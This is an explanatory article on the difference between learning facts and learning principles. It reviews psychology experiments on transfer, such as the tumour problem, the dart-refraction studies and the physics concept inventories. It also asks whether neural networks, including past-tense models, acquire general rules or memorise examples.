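# Learning facts and learning principles: how people do it, and whether neural networks acquire principles

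## What is the difference between learning a fact and learning a principle?

Learning a fact means storing the answer to one case, while learning a principle means acquiring a relation or procedure that gives the answer in many cases, including ones the learner has never met. A child who has memorized that 7 × 8 is 56 has learned a fact, but a child who understands that 7 × 8 is seven eights added together can also work out 7 × 9 or 17 × 8, given time. Teachers, psychologists and philosophers have long drawn versions of this contrast. Researchers in artificial intelligence now apply it to neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, and ask whether training gives a network general principles or only a large store of cases.

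A fact is a piece of knowledge that settles one case and that the learner cannot work out from anything else they know. Whether something counts as a fact therefore depends on the learner. For the chanting child, 7 × 8 = 56 is a fact, but the other child could derive it and may keep it in memory only for speed. A principle is a general relation or procedure that settles many cases, including new ones.

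Most real learning involves both facts and principles. Sometimes a principle covers only part of the material, and the learner must memorize the rest item by item. English verbs take "-ed" in the past tense, for example, apart from exceptions such as "went". In other cases, the learner needs stored facts to use the principle. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, a review by Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), classes theorem proving and argument as mixed in this way.

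### Adding with a table and adding with a method

There are 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 999, if 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as different problems. A learner could get them all right with a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each problem with its answer. Each entry is independent of the rest, so a learner who had stored 999,999 of them would still have no answer to the last problem. In what follows, memorisation means only this kind of learning, in which the stored answer to one example doesn't help with others.

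The method children learn at school is far smaller. To add 478 and 356, a pupil starts on the right: 8 + 6 = 14, so she writes 4 and carries 1. In the next column 7 + 5 = 12, and the carried 1 makes 13, so she writes 3 and carries 1 again. Then 4 + 3 = 7, plus the carried 1, gives 8, so the answer is 834. She needs only the 100 single-digit sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 and the carrying rule. If the numbers run up to 9,999, the table grows to 100 million entries, but the same method still works, as it does for forty-digit numbers that nobody has ever written down.

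But the method depends on memorised facts. The pupil may know by heart that 8 + 6 = 14, or she may count on six places from eight. To count, she must have memorised the order of the number words, because she can't work out from anything else she knows that "twelve" follows "eleven". So school addition combines facts with a principle. Someone memorising the table can also begin to use a principle, by noticing that the order of the two numbers makes no difference, which cuts the million entries to 500,500.

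### Rote and meaningful learning

The distinction comes from an older contrast between rote and meaningful learning. In *The Acquisition and Retention of Knowledge*, the psychologist David Ausubel traced his theory of meaningful verbal learning to a 1963 book. He focused on whether new material connects with what the learner already knows. *David Ausubel's Notion of Meaningful Learning* quotes a 1962 description of material learned by rote as "discrete and isolated entities".

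A fact can also be learned meaningfully, in Ausubel's sense, so his distinction does not quite match the one between facts and principles. The same essay describes a person who remembers a string of digits because one group matches the aircraft he usually flies in and the last four match an old basketball score, 50–61. He has learned the number meaningfully, but it is still a fact because it applies to only one case.

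In *Rote Versus Meaningful Learning* (2002), Richard Mayer distinguishes the two kinds of learning by what students can do afterwards. He imagines three students who read the same chapter on electrical circuits. Amy skims it and remembers little. Becky can list the components of a circuit but cannot diagnose a faulty one, which Mayer calls rote learning. Carla can do both. Mayer still treats remembering as a means to larger tasks, since writing a good essay requires knowing how to spell common words.

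Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, used yet another test, which is whether pupils know why a rule holds. He took the term "instrumental understanding" from Stieg Mellin-Olsen of Bergen University, and it covers what Skemp himself had called "rules without reasons", such as turning a fraction upside down and multiplying in order to divide by it. That rule settles endlessly many problems, so by the definition used here it is a principle, even for a pupil who has no idea why it works. Skemp's worry was about what happens at its edges. One boy had learned to multiply decimals by ignoring the points, multiplying, and then restoring the total number of decimal places. He applied the same recipe to division and got 4.8 ÷ 0.6 = 0.08. (The answer is 8.)

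Ausubel looked at how the learner connects new material to existing knowledge, Mayer at how well the learner performs later, and Skemp at whether the learner understands the reasons. These accounts overlap but don't form one settled theory, and the distinction between facts and principles is best treated as a working tool.

### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse with it

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. The modern debate goes back to Gilbert Ryle, who argued in the 1940s that know-how is a distinct kind of knowledge. His opponents hold that know-how is knowledge of truths of a special, practical sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the dispute, which is still open. The distinction between knowing that and knowing how doesn't match the one between facts and principles. A principle can be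 something a person knows to be true, such as that the angles of any triangle add up to 180°. Know-how can also be specific, since knowing how to open one lock may not help with any other.

The distinction between facts and principles also differs from the one between memory for events and general knowledge. According to a Salem Press reference article, the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed two partly overlapping memory systems in 1972. Episodic memory holds things that happened to a person at a particular time and place, such as a first flight. Semantic memory holds shared knowledge of language and the world, without a record of when the person learned it. "Paris is the capital of France" and "metals expand when heated" both belong to semantic memory, though only the second is a principle. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds procedural memory, which supports skills such as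 riding a bicycle and usually develops through practice.

The most damaging confusion is between being able to state a rule and being able to use it. A student can memorize F = ma (force equals mass times acceleration) the same way she memorizes the date of a battle. She has then learned it as a fact, which only helps her answer an exam question that asks for Newton's second law. Conversely, people can find something easy to do but hard to put into instructions, such as tying a shoe, an example given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*.

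Ryle adapted an argument from Lewis Carroll to explain why a stated rule is not enough. Suppose a student accepts the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too, but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. Adding more statements does not help, because the student lacks the ability to draw the inference. Some philosophers reply that such a student never understood the word "if". Either way, a learner can remember a statement without being able to apply it, and a learner holds a principle, in the sense used here, only if he or she can use it to settle cases.

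### How a neural network learns from examples

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The output depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. At first the weights are more or less random and the outputs are useless. Training consists of running examples through the network, measuring how far each output is from the right one, and changing every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A computer repeats this many times. Nobody gives the network a rule or a table. A network trained on sums receives pairs of numbers with their totals, and its weights end up with whatever values reduced the error.

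Developers usually divide their examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the network's weights, and a test set, which they keep out of training. The score on the test set measures generalisation, the ability to answer correctly on examples that were not in the training data. A test is in-distribution if its examples come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ from it systematically. For a network trained to add pairs of numbers below 1,000, a pair below 1,000 that was left out of training is in-distribution, and a pair of six-digit numbers is out-of-distribution.

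Mathematical theories of generalisation deal mostly with the in-distribution case. Ilievski and colleagues point out that there are no guarantees in general for out-of-distribution cases. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats another when results are averaged over every possible state of the world. For example, infinitely many rules match addition on all the training examples and differ from it everywhere else, so the examples alone cannot pick out addition. The learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. This bias matters most for overparameterised networks, which have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit the training data. They can store every example, yet they often generalise well.

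A language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Two common ways to teach it something afterwards are fine-tuning and in-context learning. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, which changes its weights. With in-context learning, the user puts examples or instructions into the prompt, and the model uses them in its reply without any change to its weights.

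Psychologists use some of these terms a little differently. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), reviewing generalisation in people and machines, describe three ways people deal with new objects: applying a simple rule, comparing them with objects they remember, and applying an abstract rule that carries over to quite different material. They find all three in AI systems as well. Their "in-domain" generalisation includes values outside the range a person has seen, as long as the features are the same. In machine learning, a test on such values would normally count as out-of-distribution.

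### Why familiar cases cannot settle it

The full table and the school method both score 100% on the million sums of two whole numbers below 1,000, so no test drawn from those sums can distinguish them.

Holding back a test set helps rule out a bare table, which has no entries for the held-back pairs. It does not rule out a heuristic, a shortcut that gives the right answer on some range of inputs and fails outside it. Suppose a pupil adds each column correctly but never carries. In any one column, 55 of the 100 digit pairs add up to 9 or less, so across all three columns she gets 55 × 55 × 55 = 166,375 of the million sums right. If her teacher sets only sums of that kind, she will get perfect marks on problems she has never seen. Thalmann and Schulz mention a network that might recognise cows only because they always stand against a green background. Accurate prediction is also possible without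 knowing the underlying law. Kepler described the orbits of the planets long before Newton explained them.

Skemp met a pupil who did this. The boy had learned to find the third angle of a triangle by adding the other two and subtracting from 180°. He got ten questions right, then used the same method for exterior angles and got the next five wrong. Dufresne, Leonard and Gerace (2002) compared students' answers to one question from a standard multiple-choice test on force with their answers to two related questions. A correct answer to the test question was, more often than not, a false sign of deep understanding, at least in the setting they studied.

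It is hard even to know which cases are familiar to a language model. Ilievski and colleagues report a finding by Li and Flanigan that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on later ones. The likely reason is that the older tests had leaked into its training data.

### Five signs of a principle

Better evidence comes from five kinds of observation. None is proof alone, and each can mislead in its own way.

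The most obvious evidence that a learner has acquired a principle is success on out-of-distribution cases. If a learner has practised only on numbers below 1,000 and then adds six-digit numbers correctly, it cannot be relying on a table of the practised sums or a shortcut that only works for short numbers, though it could still be using a shortcut with a wider range. Failure is also ambiguous, because a person who knows the carrying rule will still lose track when adding two forty-digit numbers in her head. Thalmann and Schulz recommend using tasks from several domains that are unknown to the person or the machine. Psychologists have long used artificial objects to make tasks unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity is much harder to ensure for a model whose developer does not disclose the training text.

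A learner with a principle should also give the same answer when the wording changes. *The role of competing knowledge structures in undermining learning*, a study of physics students, found that words associated with Newton's second law made students more likely to reason from "net force", even where that was the wrong approach. Teaching did not remove the habit and may have strengthened it. If a learner's answers change with the wording, that is good evidence that the learner relies partly on surface cues, although misreading the new wording can also change an answer. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of a principle, because someone who has only memorized the fact that Paris is the capital of France can also give the right answer to differently worded questions.

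Transfer means using what was learned on one task to do a different task. In Mayer's example, writing down the formula for Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, tests memory, while rearranging a circuit to get the most current through it tests whether the student can use the law. *How People Learn*, from the National Academies Press, ties transfer to learning with understanding, as opposed to memorising facts or following fixed procedures. It also gives a reason to be careful with negative results. Many studies of children who learned the programming language LOGO never checked how much LOGO the children knew. When researchers did check, they often found that the children had learned too little to transfer, and later studies that paid attention to this did find transfer to related tasks. Positive results can also mislead, because the learner may have picked up the second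 task separately. This is always possible for a language model trained on a large share of the internet.

Changing a premise is a stricter test. Suppose that columns now carry at eight instead of ten, so the digits run from 0 to 7. Then 27 + 15 is 44 instead of 42. The pupil adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one eight and four left over, and so writes 4 and carries 1. A learner who understands carrying can adjust, and will also keep the answers that the change doesn't affect, such as 2 + 3 = 5. A memorised answer stays the same, as in Ilievski and colleagues' example of a model that has memorised who is president of the United States, which works until the next election. But many textbooks cover base-eight arithmetic, so a model may have memorised that too. People also find it hard to stop relying on a feature that used to matter, as Thalmann and Schulz note, so someone who understands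 the principle may still answer wrongly out of habit.

The remaining sign is an internal mechanism that computes the relation. For the other four, researchers infer what a learner has learned from its answers. With people they mostly have to, because nobody can read the carrying rule off a brain. But researchers can inspect all of a network's weights and look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as working out whether a column produces a carry. They can then disable or alter those parts and see whether the answers go wrong in the way the computation predicts. They need this second step because a network may contain a quantity it never uses. Even a well-tested circuit may account for only some of the answers, while other parts of the network produce the rest by shortcuts or from memory. A mechanism that adds three-digit numbers flawlessly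 may also be unable to pass a carry into a fourth column, which only a test with longer numbers would reveal.

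## When do people learn the principle and not just the examples?

People are most likely to learn a principle when someone explains it to them with examples, or when they compare several examples and describe what they have in common. Even then, many people don't use the principle on a problem that looks different unless they're told to. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century, usually by teaching people one problem and then testing them on a changed version.

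### The dispute over shared elements

Around 1900 many educators believed in formal discipline, the idea that studying a hard subject such as Latin strengthens the mind in general. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this in 1901. In one experiment, a few people practised judging the areas of paper rectangles and then judged areas of other sizes and shapes. They improved much less on these than on the practised rectangles, and the benefit fell quickly even when the new shapes were very similar to the old ones. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two have "identical elements". For instance, practice at addition helps with multiplication because multiplying long numbers involves adding.

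But nobody had taught these people a principle, so the experiment could not show what difference one would make. Charles Judd tested this in 1908 by having schoolboys throw darts at an underwater target. Half of them also learned how water bends light. According to *Refraction of light in water* (Glessmer, 2016), the two groups did equally well during practice, but the boys who had learned the physics did much better once the depth changed.

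The change was hard because the aiming error depends on the target's depth. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target looks shallower than it is, and a dart thrown straight at where it appears to be passes over the top. Seen from nearly overhead, a target 12 inches down appears to be about 9 inches down, an error of 3 inches. At 4 inches the error is 1 inch. A boy who has learned by practice to aim a certain distance below what he sees will now aim too low, but one who knows that the error depends on depth has a reason to correct less.

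Judd described the difference only in words, so its size is unknown. Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the experiment in 1941 with air rifles and counted the shots each boy needed before he could hit the target reliably. When they lowered the water from six inches to two, boys with no explanation needed about six shots. Boys who had been told about refraction, and about how the error changes with depth, needed between four and five, a real but modest advantage. The explanation had already helped at the first depth, which Judd had not found. The boys with no explanation needed about a third fewer shots at the second depth than at the first, so practice alone also carried over.

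### Memorised and understood solutions

The Gestalt psychologist George Katona compared memorising with understanding more directly in his book *Organizing and Memorizing* (1940). One of his tasks was a card trick. The performer holds eight cards, puts the top one on the table, moves the next to the bottom of the pack, puts the next on the table, and so on until none are left. The cards put on the table must alternate in colour, starting with red. One way to learn the trick is to memorise the starting order, which is red, red, black, red, red, black, black, black.

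The other way is to learn how to find that order. The performer numbers the positions from 1 to 8 and works through the deal. The cards reach the table in the order 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 6, 4, 8, so position 1 must be red, position 3 black, position 5 red, and so on. Suppose the audience then wants two reds, two blacks, two reds and two blacks. The memorised order won't produce this sequence, but the method gives one that will in under a minute: red, red, red, black, black, red, black, black.

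Katona also used puzzles in which matchsticks form a pattern of squares. In one, 16 matches make five squares, and the task is to move three matches to leave four squares of the same size. Five separate squares would need 20 matches, so four matches in the pattern must each be a side of two squares. Four separate squares need exactly 16, so no squares can share a match in the solution. Somebody who sees this knows what to look for in any puzzle of the kind, and doesn't have to memorise which matches to move in each one.

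In Katona's experiments, people who memorised solutions did well on the problems they had practised but badly on changed ones, and people who had learned the reasons behind the solutions did better on those. Reviewers criticised Katona's small groups and loose statistics, but Hilgard, Irvine and Whipple repeated the card-trick experiments under tighter control in 1953 and confirmed the main result. Learning with understanding took longer and gave no better recall of the practised trick the next day. It helped only on new tricks, and even there people made enough mistakes that Hilgard and his colleagues ran another study of the errors.

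### The general and the tumour

Judd and Katona tested people on problems that plainly belonged with the ones they had practised. Most later experiments removed that cue, and many used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour, and surgery is impossible. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

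In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The many roads to it are mined so that a large force would set off the explosives but a small group could pass. The general sends small groups down different roads at the same time, and they meet at the fortress. Of 50 students who tackled the tumour problem without a story, 8% found the solution. Of 47 who had the story in front of them and were told to try to use it, 76% found all or part of the solution.

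The instruction mattered as much as the story. In another experiment, students memorised the general's story and two unrelated ones, supposedly as a test of memory, and then tried to solve the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who weren't told, three solved it, and perhaps only one of those had made the connection. Most of the students without the hint knew the general's solution but didn't see that it applied. They hadn't forgotten the story, since they recalled an average of 34 of its 43 statements, compared with 32 for the students with the hint.

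These groups were tiny, and Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising from a single target problem, but the pattern has held up. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint made a significant difference. Holyoak and Koh (1987) report in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* that about 10% of people typically solve the problem with no story, 30% with a story, and 75% with a story and a hint. Since 10% would have solved it without the story, only about 20% seem to make the connection for themselves.

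A story can also narrow people's thinking. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, 28% of the students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who had read about the general. Other students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and many proposed sending small groups one after another down the same road. They were then more likely than their classmates to suggest spreading the rays out over time (42% versus 14%). That doesn't work, because the rays still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

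### What two stories add

People who read only one story have little reason to separate the idea from the details. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried to help students draw the principle out of a single story. They had students summarise the story, stated the principle for them, or added a diagram, but none of these helped much. Students did better when they read two stories, one about the general and one about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a ring of people throw buckets of water at once, and then described how the stories were alike. The better their descriptions captured the shared solution, the more likely they were to solve the tumour problem.

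Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether the benefit came from reading the second story or from comparing the two. The table gives their results, with one group from 1980 for reference. Each row shows how the same people did, first without a hint and then with one.

| What people did before the tumour problem | Number of people | Solved without a hint | Solved by the end, after a hint |
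|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised one story (Gick and Holyoak) | 17 | 41% | 76% |
| Read one relevant and one unrelated story | 20 | 25% | 30% |
| Read two relevant stories, no comparison | 19 | 16% | 74% |
| Read and compared two relevant stories | 19 | 47% | 68% |
| Compared two stories, then a 30-minute gap with another task | 35 | 11% | 71% |
| Compared two stories, then a week's gap and a different room | 15 | 7% | 47% |

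Comparing the stories roughly tripled the rate of unprompted solutions, from 16% to 47%. With 19 people in a group, each person accounts for about five percentage points, so the percentages are only rough estimates. More troubling, the last two rows show that half an hour on a questionnaire for another study reduced unprompted solutions to the level of people who had never read a story. Even students who had written a good description of the shared idea did no better. So few people succeeded that the experiment couldn't show whether comparison still helped.

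Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got people to transfer the principle unprompted after a week. They needed three stories instead of two, detailed questions that directed people to the important parts, and a slight rewording of the tumour problem to bring out what it shared with the stories. A teacher can supply the stories and questions, but helpful wording is harder to count on in problems outside the classroom.

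### What has to be shared

In the experiments so far, the stories looked nothing like the tumour problem. Holyoak and Koh tried a closer match. They recruited psychology students whose textbook explained the tumour problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students came to a laboratory to solve a puzzle about a broken lightbulb. A strong laser would mend the filament but shatter the glass, and a weak one would do neither. Without a hint, 17 of these 21 students (81%) proposed aiming several weak lasers from different directions, compared with one of ten students from classes with other textbooks.

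A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is, and Holyoak and Koh thought this was the most likely reason for the high rate. The students had also had an illustrated explanation and a class discussion, which is more teaching than a story in a booklet provides. In a second experiment, Holyoak and Koh varied surface and structural similarities separately. Surface features, such as the type of ray, and structural features, which determine what solutions will work, both affected whether people thought of the earlier problem. Once people had a hint, the structural features mattered more.

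Thorndike and Woodworth were therefore right that transfer is usually narrow. People are reminded of a problem largely by what it looks like, so they can fail to use a principle they have learned when nothing on the surface brings it to mind. It is harder to judge whether their theory explains transfer, because that depends on what counts as an element. In 1903 Thorndike included "ideas of method and general principles" among the most important ones. Under that definition the theory fits Judd's dart experiment, but it would also fit almost any other result. Singley and Anderson made the idea testable in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989). They wrote out the steps people follow in each of two tasks, such as using two different text editors, and predicted the time saved on the second from the number of steps in common. On this account, a principle transfers when it is itself one of the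 shared steps.

The evidence for formal discipline is much weaker. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of programmes such as memory exercises, video games, music and chess. People improved on tasks like the ones they had practised, but the benefit to very different abilities was about zero once the analysis corrected for unpublished failures and compared the trainees with people who had done some other activity. Gobet and Sala reached the same conclusion in a 2023 review. These programmes try to strengthen a general capacity rather than teach a principle that applies to the new task, so the result isn't evidence against Judd.

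People sometimes apply a principle they learned in one subject to another. Bassok and Holyoak taught one group of students about arithmetic progressions in algebra, where a quantity grows by the same amount at each step, and another group about constant acceleration in physics, which uses the same mathematics. Most of the algebra students recognised that their method fitted the physics problems, but the physics students almost never used theirs on the algebra problems. The physics students had learned the equations as facts about speeds and distances, while the algebra students had practised on many kinds of quantity and had less reason to tie the method to any of them.

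### Physics students who can calculate

If surface features govern what people are reminded of, experts must learn to see past them. *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories* describes it as well documented that experts and novices represent problems very differently. The best-known evidence is a study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), who asked eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had completed a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates grouped inclined-plane problems together and spring problems together. The doctoral students sorted by the principle needed for the solution, such as conservation of energy, so a spring problem and an inclined-plane problem could end up in the same group.

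Sixteen people is a small sample, and sorting problems is a different task from solving them. The study also can't show whether the doctoral students solved problems well because they saw the principles, or came to see them after solving thousands of problems.

Practice alone does not seem to be enough to learn a principle. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer's Force Concept Inventory (1992) is a multiple-choice test on force and motion that needs no calculation. One question is about a collision between a heavy truck and a small car. The two exert equal forces on each other, by Newton's third law, but many students answer that the truck exerts more. The wrong options are based on beliefs that interviews and earlier tests had shown to be common. Many students who get good marks on ordinary physics problems still choose these options. They can put numbers into F = ma but think that a ball moving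 upwards must have an upward force on it.

Kim and Pak (2002) studied 27 first-year students in Korea, where students do many exercises before university. These students had solved about 1,500 mechanics problems on average. Many still had the usual difficulties with basic concepts, and those who had solved more problems didn't clearly understand the concepts better.

How a course is taught makes more difference. Richard Hake (1998) collected scores on the inventory and a closely related test from 62 physics courses with about 6,500 students. For each class, he calculated the share of the possible improvement that students achieved. A class that rises from 40% to 55%, for example, has gained 15 of the 60 points available, or 0.25. Courses built mainly on lectures averaged 0.23, less than a quarter of the possible improvement. Courses in which students regularly predicted results, discussed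 them and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. Teachers volunteered their data, and those who had redesigned their courses may have been unusually keen, so the method may not explain the whole gap. The inventory is also an imperfect measure, since Dufresne and colleagues found that a right answer on such a test does not always mean the student understands.

### Rule learners and example learners

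So far, the principle has been something a teacher or a story could supply, but in function-learning experiments people have to find it themselves. They see one quantity, such as the dose of a drug, and try to predict another, such as its effect, before learning the correct value. After they have done many trials with mid-range doses, the researcher tests them on new doses, including much higher and lower ones. If they have learned the rule, their predictions for these extreme doses should follow it, whereas if they have only stored examples, their predictions should stay close to the answers for the highest and lowest doses in training.

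DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) found that people do extrapolate, and do it best when the relation is a straight line. The researchers also showed that remembered examples could produce much the same behaviour without a general rule. In their model, the learner recalls the nearest examples and extends a straight line through them. Suppose the true rule is "square the number" and training stops at 10. The learner remembers that 9 goes with 81 and 10 with 100, a rise of 19 for one step. For 15, the learner adds five such steps to 100 and answers 195, when the right answer is 225. On a straight-line relation, the same procedure gives perfect answers at any distance. The size and direction of people's errors on curved relations are therefore better evidence of whether they learned a general rule than correct extrapolation is. People's errors were closer to those of this model, which combines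 remembered examples with a straight-line rule, than to those of a pure rule or a pure store of examples.

Averages like these can also hide two different kinds of learner. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014) trained people on a relation shaped like a V, again using only the middle of the range. Among people who had learned the training examples well, some, called rule learners, continued the two arms of the V for values outside that range. Others, called exemplar learners, gave answers close to the ones they had learned at its edges. It was hard to tell the two groups apart from their training scores.

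The same people then learned to sort objects into categories. Some of the test objects looked like a remembered member of one category but fitted the general pattern of another. People who had continued the V were less likely to classify these objects by resemblance. They also did better when a category depended on an abstract relation and the test used completely new objects. McDaniel and his colleagues took this as a sign that the tendency is fairly stable within a person, though it also correlated with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Perhaps exemplar learners would look for a rule too if the task were less demanding. In a later study of university chemistry courses, Frey, Cahill and McDaniel found that students who extrapolated in the laboratory task got better exam marks than those who did not, after allowing for their admission test scores.

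Storing examples leads to correct predictions when the relation goes flat outside the practised range, whereas a rule learner would wrongly extend the trend. Researchers have since given neural networks tasks of this kind.

### What helps, and how often people still fail

Comparing cases has the strongest support. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call it the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer, and note that learners often study cases one at a time. Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013) combined 57 experiments on comparing cases and found an average benefit of half a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to about the 69th percentile of those who did not compare. Comparison can also help when people are already facing a new problem. In a version of the tumour experiment, people who compared two unsolved problems were more likely to remember a useful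 story they had read earlier, but solving the two problems separately did not have this effect.

Explanation helps by a similar amount when learners do it themselves. Bisra and colleagues (2018) pooled studies in which students had to explain material to themselves and found a benefit of 0.55 standard deviations, though many of the tests measured memory or familiar problems rather than transfer. Explanations from a teacher work best with examples. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that bigger samples give more reliable averages. The abstract rule and worked examples each improved reasoning about everyday problems, and people who got both improved most. This seems to conflict with the tumour experiments, where stating the principle did not help. One difference is that people already half believed the rule that Fong and his colleagues taught,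 while few students come to the laboratory with any notion of converging forces.

Varied examples help if the learner has to tell different kinds apart. Brunmair and Richter (2019) reviewed experiments in which people practised several types of item mixed together instead of one type at a time. Mixing helped people recognise painters' styles, helped somewhat less with mathematics problems, and made people worse at learning lists of words. Too much variety may also hide what the examples have in common, especially from beginners.

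Prior knowledge affects whether people learn the principle, because it determines which features they notice. Novick (1988) gave students problems that shared either a solution method or only surface details with an earlier problem. Students with high mathematics scores made more use of the shared method and were quicker to give up on a misleading resemblance. These students may also be better at reasoning in general, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to knowledge.

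Failure rates differ across these cases. In the tumour experiments, about 70% of people miss the solution straight after reading a story, around 90% miss it after a short break and another task, and a quarter still miss it with a hint. Most of these failures happen because people don't notice that an idea they already know applies. The physics students have a different and probably more serious problem. Telling them that the truck question is about Newton's third law may not help, because many can recite the law and still believe the truck pushes harder.

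## What happens when a rule has exceptions or needs stored facts?

When a rule has exceptions, people memorise the exceptions and use the rule for everything else, although children go through a period of applying the rule to verbs and nouns that don't follow it. Psychologists still disagree about whether this takes one mental mechanism or two. When a method needs stored facts, such as the single-digit sums in school addition, children often work out the answers at first and later remember them.

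### "Went", then "goed", then "went" again

Jean Berko showed in 1958 that children know the regular English endings, such as "-ed" for the past tense, as rules. She showed them a picture of an invented animal and said, "This is a wug." Then she showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Children said "wugs", a word they could never have heard. They also added "-ed" to the invented verb "gling" instead of changing it to "glang", even though they knew pairs such as "sing" and "sang".

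Children also apply the rule where adults don't. A child who has been saying "went" and "came" may start to say "goed" and "comed", and only later return to the right forms. Psychologists call this U-shaped learning because accuracy falls and then recovers. These mistakes are good evidence that children are using a rule, since they rarely hear anyone say "goed".

But the dip is shallow. Marcus and colleagues (1992) examined 11,521 irregular past-tense forms in the recorded speech of 83 children and found a median error rate of 2.5%. Schuler, Yang and Newport cite a later figure of about 8% in *Testing the Tolerance Principle*. They report that the opposite mistake, such as "wope" for "wiped", makes up no more than 0.2% of cases. Accuracy also doesn't dip for all verbs at once. A child may alternate between "came" and "comed" for some time while getting other irregular verbs right.

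### One network, or a rule and a memory?

David Rumelhart and James McClelland argued in 1986 that a learner could behave like this without having a rule. They built a small neural network that took in the sounds of a verb and produced the sounds of its past tense. Its single layer of adjustable weights handled both regular and irregular verbs. They first trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 more verbs, about four-fifths of them regular, and went through the full list 190 times. The network learned the first ten verbs, began adding "-ed" to the irregular ones once training included the new verbs, and then gradually returned to the correct forms.

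In a long 1988 rebuttal, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued that the U-shape came from the training schedule, which suddenly added many regular verbs. Surveys had found that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs in speech to children stays constant, so children experience no similar change. Pinker and Prince also estimated that the network ranked the right past tense highest for only about 67% of verbs. It made some errors that children hardly ever make, such as "ated" for "ate" and "pang" for "pinged".

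They traced some of the trouble to how the network represented words. It broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds and ignored the order of the groups. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" means "straight" and "algalgal" means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same groups, so the network could not have told them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no groups in common, so the network would have treated them as unrelated.

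Pinker and Prince proposed two mechanisms instead of one. A rule adds "-ed" to any verb, while a separate memory holds irregular forms and blocks the rule whenever it retrieves one. On this account, a child says "goed" when she fails to recall "went" in time. The memory works by association, so an irregular pattern can occasionally spread to a similar verb, but the rule should work equally well for any verb, whatever it sounds like.

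Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes tested that last prediction in 2003 by asking adults for the past tense of invented verbs such as "spling" and "dize". People were more inclined to add "-ed" to an invented verb when similar English verbs reliably take it. This counts against a single all-purpose rule. Albright and Hayes proposed instead that people hold many rules, some very broad and others covering only a few similar verbs, and trust each one according to how well it has worked. Studies of brain damage have not settled the matter. Some found patients who had trouble mainly with regular verbs or mainly with irregular ones, but other researchers have questioned what those results mean.

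### What later networks can do

The performance problems have largely gone away. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained a network that reads a verb one sound at a time and produces its past tense the same way, which keeps the sounds in order. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and held some back for testing. After 100 passes through the training verbs, the network got 99.9% of the regular ones and 97.6% of the irregular ones right. It got 98.9% of the regular verbs held back for testing right.

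The network scored 28.6% on irregular test verbs, which is about right, because nobody can know that the past tense of "throw" is "threw" without having seen it. The network produced "throwed". It did get "retold" and "slung", but it had seen "told" and "clung" in training.

Kirov and Cotterell trained their network on the same verbs throughout. They didn't see an overall U-shape, but some individual verbs switched between correct and incorrect forms, as they do in children. The network produced "clinged" after five passes through the training verbs, "clung" after 11, "clinged" again after 14, and settled on "clung" after 40. Its preferences on Albright and Hayes's invented verbs also matched people's slightly better than Albright and Hayes's computer model did.

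That match was unreliable. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained 20 copies of the network from different random starting weights. All of them learned the real verbs, but their agreement with people on the regular forms of invented verbs ranged from 0.15 to 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the forms. Corkery and her colleagues then trained 50 copies and treated each as a different person. The older rule-based model still fitted the human data better than the networks on six of eight measures. For four invented verbs, the network consistently preferred an irregular form where people nearly always chose the regular one.

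Stopping the training earlier improved the network's match with people. The match was closest after only ten passes, but at that point the network could produce just 6.5% of the real irregular verbs. So a single network can learn the English past tense, which Pinker and Prince doubted, but this does not show that people learn it the same way.

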